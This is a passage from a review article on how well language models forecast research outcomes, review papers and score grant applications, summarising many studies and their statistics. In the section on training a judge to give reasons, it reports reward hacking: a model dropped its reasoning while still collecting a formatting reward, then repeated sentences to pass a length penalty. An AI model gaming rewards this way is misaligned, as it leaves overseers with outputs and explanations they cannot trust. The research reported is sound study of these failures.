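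They then had a language model suggest further shortcuts by comparing ideas the system picked with ideas it rejected. Across 289 suggested features, accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% when it had less. Complexity and specialisation had some of the largest effects. The system is therefore less reliable when a simple, general idea beats a complicated one. This doesn't prove that it uses a shortcut, because a good judge would also favour a feature that really makes ideas work.

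The ideas in all of these tests come from published papers. Researchers rarely publish a method that loses to everything they compare it with, so the tests contain few of the weak ideas that would make up much of a large pool of model-written proposals. Weak ideas might be easier to spot, or they might be harder to judge because they look different from anything in the training pairs.

### Leaderboards and a much smaller model

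*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, by Srujan Mule, Aniketh Garikaparthi and Manasi Patwardhan, takes its pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. It uses the same both-orders rule, but each question covers only one benchmark. The researchers kept 869 of the 11,488 pairs for testing.

Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1% after fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored 71% on pairs with close results and about 85% on pairs with wider gaps. This pattern would be expected if its predictions reflected some real knowledge, and GPT-5's scores did not show it.

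Qwen3, which reached 77.1% after training, started at 20.1%, or 25.3% when it reasoned before answering. Independent guessing scores 25%, so Qwen3 showed no skill at first, with or without reasoning. The abstract sets the 77.1% beside a pre-training figure of 30% for 8-billion-parameter models, but the 30% is the score of Meta's Llama 3.1, which reached only 56.5% with the same training.

Leaderboards may also make the task easier, because they collect results over many years. An entry from before large pretrained models can be paired with one that uses them, and the model may then be able to pick the better entry just by recognising the newer kind of method. Mule and colleagues also kept a similar mix of years in the training and test sets, so the model could learn from results that came out later than those it had to predict. Wen and colleagues avoided this by requiring every test pair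 to include a newer idea.

Two further test sets measure how much of the skill carries over. One is Wen and colleagues' set, and the other has 705 pairs from fields outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, with results from 2024 or later.

| Score with both orders required | Own test set | Test set of Wen and colleagues | Fields outside NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20% | 3% | 4% |
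| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning first | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on answers alone | 77% | 63% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, best version trained to reason | 71% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 61% | – | 46% |

The untrained model almost certainly scored 3% and 4% because it was choosing by position. It would have been right about half the time if it had seen each pair only once.

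Mule and colleagues compare their 67% on the second test set with the 51% that GPT-4.1 scored with retrieval but without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77%, is a fairer comparison. The sets may also differ slightly, since they count 1,750 pairs in theirs. Still, 67% is a good result for a small model trained on a different kind of data. Outside NLP, the small model's advantage over GPT-5 nearly disappeared, so much of what the training added seems specific to NLP.

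### Training a judge to give reasons

Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its choices. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a reward strengthens the successful ones. A correct choice earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could earn one more point by putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format.

The model soon stopped giving reasons but still earned the formatting reward. This is reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing what the designers intended. When the team penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated the same three or four sentences to reach that length and still scored 73%.

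The remedy was to first train the model on a small set of explanations taken from papers. After one form of reinforcement learning, the model then produced coherent reasoning and scored 71.35%. After another, it scored exactly the same, but its explanations shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Since the model was equally accurate with good and bad explanations, a convincing explanation from such a model is little evidence that its choice is right.

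### Predicting the experiments of AI agents

Researchers can also test predictions against the many small experiments that AI agents run and record when they do machine learning research. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 18,438 pairs of programs that agents had written for 26 tasks and asked models which program in each pair scored higher. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 61.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because this test doesn't require a model to judge each pair correctly in both orders.

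Part of the model's success came from matching the program to the data. It scored 56.7% with the code alone and 61.3% with a written analysis of the dataset. With an analysis of the wrong dataset, it scored 56.8%, about the same as with the code alone. When the model ranked longer lists, which offer more ways to be wrong, its first choice was the best program only 31% of the time. Even so, Zheng and colleagues built an agent that drafts several programs and runs only the most promising, and it reached good solutions six times faster than an agent that ran every program.

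Newer models appear to do better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to working programs for eight data science competitions. Five models then predicted the new score after each change, given the current program and its score, the idea and the edited code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra predicted the direction correctly for 76% of the changes, and Kimi K3, the weakest model, did so for 69%.

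These figures probably overstate how well the models would do on a real pool of ideas. For half of the changes, Bansal and colleagues asked the proposing model for a plausible idea that would make the score worse. This gave a wide range of outcomes, but telling good changes from bad ones is easier than choosing among ideas that are all meant to help. Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation on a task about toxic comments but 39% on one about dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained only 2% on a task about leaves.

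Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any sensible forecaster with incomplete information will do this, because it can't tell in advance which changes will have extreme results. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how large the real effect is, on average, for a given prediction. Going by the published figures, when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of one standard deviation, the real change averages about 0.8. By this measure, Opus 5.5 slightly overestimates effects, and the other four models overestimate them more.

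Records of earlier experiments can improve predictions more than using a better model does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models. The average correlation between Claude Opus 5's ranking of new experiments and their true order rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with records from the same project. Among 13 models compared on one project, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them.

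Records from other projects also helped, though less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison. But a change that worked in one project may fail in another. For example, several projects had improved when researchers switched to Muon, an optimiser (an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training). A simple statistical method therefore predicted that a Muon variant would help a project called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse, even without the records.

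A judge can also specialise in a fixed set of tasks. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on nearly 500,000 logged runs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and its final score. The prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training. The new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training runs, which matters a great deal because copying the score of the most similar earlier program came within 5% of the true score 56% of the time. The trained model came that close 78% of the time.

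Ko and colleagues then let an agent rely on the model's prediction when the model was confident, and run the program when it wasn't. The agent also ran any program predicted to set a new best score. This reduced the time spent on real runs while broadly preserving the quality of the results. Forecasts can also help decide which training runs to continue. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made this choice based on what had changed and on the early results. It came close to the best final result with 34% to 43% less training budget than a rule that continued whichever runs were ahead.

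All these experiments start from a working system and produce a numerical result, but much alignment research has no benchmark that could provide one. Most of the experiments also test small changes to code. When Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result both times. For larger and vaguer ideas, the outcome may depend much more on what happens during the project.

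### What researchers thought of the ideas on paper

The best evidence on larger ideas comes from two linked studies with human researchers. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 NLP researchers each wrote one idea about prompting, or how to word instructions to a language model. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics, but only about 200 of the 4,000 it drafted for each topic were distinct. Another model rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers then wrote 298 reviews.

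The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the unit of analysis. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the agent's ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best work, since 37 of the 49 researchers had thought of their idea on the spot.

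Reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups rated the same ideas best and worst. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for finished papers submitted to ICLR, whose reviewers could see results.

The best judge model agreed with the reviewers only 53.3% of the time. In an earlier check, it had picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs of ICLR submissions rewritten as proposals. Those submissions described finished projects, and the rewritten versions may have kept traces of what the researchers had learned by doing them. A judge that does well on such proposals may therefore do much worse on untried ideas.

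### What happened when researchers carried them out

For the second study, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from the first one, 24 from the agent and 19 from humans. The researchers could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper on the results, and 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. These are the average scores out of 10 for the ideas before and after execution:

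| | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The evidence that the human ideas were better in the end is weaker. The human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when Si and colleagues counted every review separately, but no difference was significant when they counted each project once. Counting each project once is safer, because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

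The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they saw the results. For example, one method barely improved on a simple prompt that asked for empathy. They also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned when reading the proposals.

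Some of the agent's plans were also unrealistic. Six of its 24 ideas called for human evaluation of the results, for instance by native speakers of several languages, which Si and colleagues replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had praised a proposal for its human evaluation. But even without these six ideas, the agent's scores fell significantly more than the human ones. Selection may also explain some of the fall, because the agent's ideas were picked from a large pool for how good they looked on paper, which made them more likely than the human ideas to be overrated.

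The early scores showed little sign of predicting which projects would turn out well, which matters more to someone choosing between ideas. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the agent's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, and the correlation for excitement about the agent's ideas was −0.32. With 24 and 19 projects respectively, these figures are very imprecise, and a true correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with both overall results. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes the correlations towards zero. The study therefore can't show that early scores are useless, but it gives no support for relying on them.

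Wen and colleagues used the same project to test their fine-tuned system on unpublished ideas. They obtained 35 of the ideas with their results, paired each with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system was right on 21 (63.6%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result is encouraging but could be luck. How good this accuracy is also depends on how many of the ideas beat their baselines. After execution, the average effectiveness scores were below 5, the score for mixed results, so many of the ideas may have failed to beat their baselines. If 21 of the 33 failed, always choosing the baseline would have been just as accurate.

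## Reviewing finished papers

A finished paper should be easier to judge than a plan, because reviewers can see whether the idea worked. Conferences have run very large trials of language models as paper reviewers, because submissions are growing faster than the supply of human reviewers. AAAI, a conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before.

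A model can write comments that help reviewers and authors, or it can decide which papers are good. Success at the first task doesn't show that a model can do the second. Almost every paper has flaws, so a model could find five real ones in each of two papers and still be unable to tell which paper is better.

### How an automated reviewer works

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes AAAI's system. The system first converts the paper's PDF into text with markup for equations and tables, and gives the model both the PDF and the text. The model then goes through the paper five times, looking in turn for problems with how it frames its question (its "story"), its presentation, its evaluations, its correctness and its significance. The model can run Python code to check calculations during the passes on evaluations and correctness, and search the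 web for earlier work during the pass on significance. It then combines its findings into a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and mistakes about the paper, and revises it.

AAAI's system gives no scores, but a system that decides between papers needs them. The Automated Reviewer, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built for *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, follows the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It reviews each paper five times and scores its soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. It then weighs the reviews, as a senior reviewer called an area chair would, and accepts or rejects the paper.

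Biswas and colleagues tested whether the extra passes help. They had a model plant 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy, and compared the full system with a single prompt that asked for a review.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
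| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system was better on every type of error, but the test counted only the planted errors that a review mentioned. It didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything as an error would have scored well.

### Comments for reviewers and authors

The best evidence on comments comes from a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* Their system read the human reviews and suggested improvements where it found vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, or unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked only, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that the paper had a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular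 dataset.

Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the suggestions. Other copies merged the two lists, removed errors and nitpicks, and formatted the result. The system posted the review only if it passed automated tests. Each review cost about 50 cents.

The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback, and the system posted feedback on 18,946 of them. It rated most of the others good enough already. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback. If none of those reviews changed, the update rate for all selected reviews was 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group.

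The updates seem to have made the reviews better. Two researchers compared the original and updated versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews whose writers adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was probably smaller. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies to reviews that the system had selected for feedback.

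The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, not a significant difference. Acceptance rates can't show whether decisions became more accurate, because better reviews should help some papers and hurt others.

AAAI's pilot gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest difference was for finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. On the other three measures, respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more, contained more technical errors and gave slightly more bad advice.

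The survey is weaker evidence than the ICLR trial. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether the committee made better decisions. Authors gave about two thirds of the ratings of human reviews, while committee members gave about two thirds of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may also resent a human reviewer who gave them a low score, and the AI reviews had no scores. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 56% said it hadn't.

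The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. This fits the planted-error test, where errors about significance were the hardest to find.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Unlike surveys of what people think of a whole review, the study had scientists judge whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. On a combined measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The test somewhat favoured the models because they could make at most five criticisms and had to attach evidence to each. The human reviewers made about nine on average, which probably included more minor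 points.

Criticisms from two AI reviewers also overlapped more often than those from two human reviewers (21% of the time, compared with 3%), so a second model adds less to a panel than a second person does. Because all 82 papers were eventually published, the study doesn't show whether models can distinguish papers that deserve publication from those that don't.

Conferences have begun to set rules for language models in peer review. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another machine learning conference, has two policies for 2026, one of which lets reviewers use language models that meet its privacy requirements. It also reports that ICLR's 2026 rules treat hiding instructions to a language model in a paper as research misconduct. But in a survey by *Nature*, more than half of researchers said they used AI in peer review, often against official guidance.

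### How often human committees agree

Researchers usually test a model's ability to pick good papers by comparing its choices with a conference's decisions. Judging the model's score requires knowing how well a second human committee would match those decisions. NeurIPS has measured this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

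The average scores from the two committees in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that two judges put a random pair of papers in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For r = 0.59, this is about 70%. The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for any judge. A judge that knew the average verdict of a very large number of committees would have a correlation of √0.59, or 0.77, with a single committee, and would agree with that committee on about 78% of pairs. So a model that agrees with a committee on 70% of pairs does as well as a second committee, and couldn't do much better.

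The two committees agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021 they picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special recognition, and only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Triage depends on identifying the top submissions, so a single panel's top picks would be a poor reference label for testing it.

After correcting for some reviewers being more generous than others, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. Among accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with citations seven years later, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which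 makes any correlation harder to see and may partly explain the weak correlation among them.

Models are more consistent than human reviewers. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, found that the system's decisions were very stable when the same model judged the papers twice, and presents this as a more reliable signal than human review. But consistent decisions aren't necessarily good ones. As Cortes and Lawrence note, two committees that chose papers by counting their references would also be consistent. Averaging the scores of several human reviewers cancels some of their errors, but averaging repeated runs of one model doesn't remove the errors it makes every time.

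### Predicting acceptance decisions

Lu and colleagues compared their Automated Reviewer with the 2021 committees. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a judge gets right. The Automated Reviewer judged ICLR papers, and the human row shows how well one NeurIPS committee predicted the other.

| Judge | Accepted papers that it rejects | Rejected papers that it accepts | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
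|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 52% | 17% | 66% | 73% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 17% | 45% | 69% | 65% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 17% | 52% | 66% | 63% |
| Always reject, papers from 2025 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 56% |

The model could not have seen the 2025 decisions in training. Its balanced accuracy was three points lower on those papers, which is within the margin of error, so contamination probably had little effect on its accuracy.

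The Automated Reviewer matches human reviewers on balanced accuracy, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it performs on par with them. But its rate of wrongly accepting papers is close to the human rate of wrongly rejecting them, and vice versa. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and would accept 30. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would recommend 25 of those 30, along with 36 of the other 70. A second human committee would recommend only 14 of the 30, along with 12 of the others. The conference could use the Automated Reviewer to discard 39 papers and lose only five that it wanted. It couldn't use the Automated Reviewer to choose the best 30, because 61 papers would be recommended. A stricter bar would shorten that list, but would also remove more of the papers the conference wanted.

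The comparison with humans is also rough because the papers came from different conferences, and the NeurIPS committees could read the authors' replies and discuss each paper. An earlier version of the reviewer, which used GPT-4o, did about as well in *The AI Scientist* (2024), with a balanced accuracy of 65% on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. Noise in the conferences' decisions may partly explain the lack of clear progress since then.

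Lu and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer to judge papers by The AI Scientist, a program that chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers the program wrote using newer models, and they take this as evidence that the papers are improving. But they had compared its decisions with human reviewers' only on papers written by people. Independent reviewers judged only three of the program's papers, submitted to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored high enough to be accepted. According to the preprint of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the Automated Reviewer and the human researchers on the team both rated all three below the standard for a main conference. Three papers are too few to show that the Automated Reviewer works as well on machine-written papers as on those written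 by people.

### How models' ratings differ from human ones

In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They had 12 models from five companies review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, and compared each model's rating out of 10 with the average from the paper's human reviewers. Most models gave higher ratings than the human reviewers did. Meta's Llama 3.3 overrated papers the most, by an average of 1.8 points for ICLR 2025 and 2.4 points for NeurIPS 2022. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated the ICLR papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers did.

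The average gap between a model's ratings and human ratings is a poor measure of whether the model can rank papers. A model that added two points to every human rating would have a large gap but rank the papers perfectly, while one that gave every paper the same score could have no gap but wouldn't rank them. The spread of the ratings is more informative. For the ICLR 2025 papers on AI safety and fairness, several models had small average gaps, but their ratings of individual papers ranged from about two points below the human average to four points above it.

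Some models also barely separated the papers at the top of the scale. Llama 3.3 gave 97% of the sample a score of 8 or more, although about a quarter of the ICLR 2025 papers in it had been rejected. GPT-5.4 scored only 4% of the sample that high, and its smaller version scored none that high. The share of papers accepted at a cutoff of 8 would therefore depend heavily on the model.

Li and colleagues also report that models overrate weak papers in particular. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had found the same in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*. GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers and overrated those with low human ratings, but its ratings of strong papers were closer to the human ones. This happened even though the researchers had given the model, for each possible score, an example paper that had received that score from all its reviewers.

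Models could produce this pattern even if they recognise the flaws in weak papers. Some papers get low human ratings because their reviewers happened to be harsh, and an independent judge would tend to rate those papers higher. An independent judge should also rate the top papers lower, because some of them had lenient reviewers, but if a model rates all papers higher, that can hide this effect. Suppose human ratings average 5.5, and a model's ratings average one point higher but are spread half as widely. The model would give 5.25 to a paper that people rate 3, which looks like serious overrating, and 7.75 to a paper that people rate 8, which looks accurate. Yet it would rank the papers exactly as people do. A user could correct these scores with simple arithmetic, but that wouldn't help if models can't recognise weak work. Average gaps between model and human ratings can't distinguish between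 these explanations.

The content of the models' reviews gives some reason for concern. For seven of the models, the share of criticisms about clarity was 14 to 20 percentage points lower than for human reviewers. For five models, the share about reproducibility was 8 to 13 points higher. Most of those five often complained about missing code or data, which a reviewer can do without understanding the paper's idea. Zhu and colleagues found that human reviewers put more emphasis on novelty and clear presentation, while GPT-5-mini put more on rigorous experiments and technical implementation.

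Most of these tests use machine learning papers whose human reviews were already public. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) set out a test on social science papers. GPT-5 Pro would first rate 59 papers that paid experts had already evaluated, and then papers whose expert evaluations were not yet public, so that it could not have seen those evaluations.

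### What a proposal leaves out

Results are the most important thing that a paper has and a proposal lacks. With them, a reviewer can check whether the numbers support the claims, whether the comparisons are fair and whether the effect is large enough to matter. AAAI's system was best at finding errors in evaluations and correctness, but a proposal has no results to check and often few calculations. The system was worst at judging the significance of the question, which matters at least as much for a proposal as for a paper.

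Polish is also weaker evidence about a proposal than about a finished paper. When people write a paper themselves, careful prose and complete tables suggest that they ran the experiments carefully too. A language model can write equally polished proposals for good and bad ideas.

Submitted papers, like the published ideas in the machine learning tests, have also been through a round of selection that new proposals haven't. For each paper, somebody thought the idea was worth months of work, got the method to run and found results worth reporting.

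In the studies by Si and colleagues, human reviewers agreed with one another much less on untried ideas than on ICLR papers, and the best judge model agreed with them on untried ideas only slightly more often than chance. A model that reaches a balanced accuracy of 66% on finished papers would therefore probably score lower on proposals.

A model's ability to write useful comments should carry over from papers to plans better than its ability to give accurate scores. A plan can already have a missing baseline, an unfair comparison or a close precedent in the literature, and a model that finds such problems in papers should find some of them in plans. The comments are also more useful at that stage, because the researchers can still change the experiment.

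## Scoring grant applications

Grant review is the closest large-scale precedent for ranking research ideas, because funders have long judged research plans before anyone carries them out, and they keep the plans and the scores. It also shows the standard a judge model has to meet, since the alternative is usually a few busy reviewers who often disagree.

### How funders decide

Outside experts usually score grant applications first, and a panel then ranks those that remain. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government funding of academic research. The outside reviewers score each application from 1 to 6, and applications with low average scores go no further. Panel members read the remaining applications and their reviews, then give their own scores from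 0 to 10. The panel then meets to agree on a ranking, without knowing how many applications will be funded.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, converts panel scores into percentiles, where 0 is best, and generally funds applications in that order until the budget runs out. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, noted that the cut-off was rarely above the 20th percentile and had been near the 10th at some institutes. With so few applications funded, most of the decisions that affect funding are between good applications and slightly better ones.

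### How far reviewers agree

The best-known test of NIH reviewers, by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, found no agreement among them. The team simulated the agency's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications because they couldn't get the records of real reviews. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), each reviewer's scores were consistent with the strengths and weaknesses they had listed, but reviewers differed in how much a given number of weaknesses lowered the score.

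*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. A panel's final scores can therefore be an unreliable reference label even when its members agree.

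The applications in Pier's study had all eventually won funding, which may explain much of the result. When applications are nearly equal in quality, even small errors by reviewers can change their ranking. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant review*, using 72 biomedical applications, each scored by three people. Across all 72, they estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the top applications, the estimates were low and sometimes exactly zero.

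Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, list earlier figures for single reviewers of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder. Averaging helps. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has

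$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With r = 0.26, three reviewers reach 0.51. It would take nine to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability.

Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, where reliability averaged between 0.50 and 0.65. Reviewers who regularly departed from their colleagues accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Another 24% arose because some applications divide reviewers more than others, and 55% remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. A judge model that applies one standard to every application would remove the quirks of individual reviewers, but those quirks seem to cause little of the disagreement.

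*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of applications to a European Union research programme, found very high agreement among reviewers' independent assessments, and between those assessments and the score the reviewers settled on together. It suggests that the high quality of the applications may be part of the reason. If nearly every application gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close together even if they would rank the applications differently.

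### Whether panel scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree often and still, on average, favour the applications that lead to better research. In the largest test of this, a 2015 analysis of 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, a score ten percentile points worse predicted about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The analysis compared grants from the same year and field whose applicants had similar track records, so the reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

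Fang and colleagues reanalysed these data the following year and were much more pessimistic. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because few others would be funded now. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

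Both findings can be true because the average difference is small compared with the variation between grants. In the reanalysis, a difference of ten percentile points corresponded to about 96 citations on average, while the standard deviation of citations per grant was 574 in the full data. An average difference of that size is easy to detect across 100,000 grants, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two grants.

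The two analyses also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the first, scores were most informative among the very best applications, including for predicting papers in the top 0.1% by citations. Fang and colleagues found that grants with percentiles of 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest, but that scores from 3 to 20 made little difference. So panels may be able to recognise a few outstanding applications but not rank the many good ones below them. Neither analysis included rejected applications, so neither shows whether panels turned down good ones.

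### Swedish fellowships from 1994

Few researchers have tested language models on grant applications, because funders usually keep rejected applications and their scores confidential. Sweden's law on public access to official documents provided an exception. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested six medium-sized open models on 142 of these applications.

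The researchers scanned the paper applications, corrected the text by hand, removed personal information and used a model to translate the Swedish parts into English. Each model then scored every application five times, rating the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4. The researchers repeated in the prompt that the year was 1994 so that the models wouldn't mark the plans down for being out of date.

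The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.22 with the reviewers' rankings. The correlations were weak but mostly positive on all three criteria. They seemed lowest for Mobility, one of the three programmes, but it had only 24 applications. Any success on competence is odd, because the models were given only the proposal and not the applicant's details. Their rankings may have reflected signs of competence in the writing, or reviewers who liked a plan may also have rated its author highly.

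Giving the models more to read didn't help. Thelwall and colleagues list the correlations with the reviewers' scores for each model:

| Model | Title and summary | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Magistral Small (Mistral) | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.21 | – |

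With 142 applications, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.18 to 0.47, so the differences between models, or between summaries and full texts, could be due to chance. But the full text should have given the models a clear advantage if they had been assessing methods in detail. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns, not meaningful evaluations. A model may have learned, for instance, which topics and methods reviewers in a field tend to like.

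Scores from two panels that assessed the same applications had a correlation of 0.62, about twice the best model's. But this figure comes from only 26 applications, and panels probably agree more than individual reviewers do. If Wennerås and Wold were right that these reviewers were biased against women, a model that matched the reviewers' scores perfectly would have reproduced that bias.

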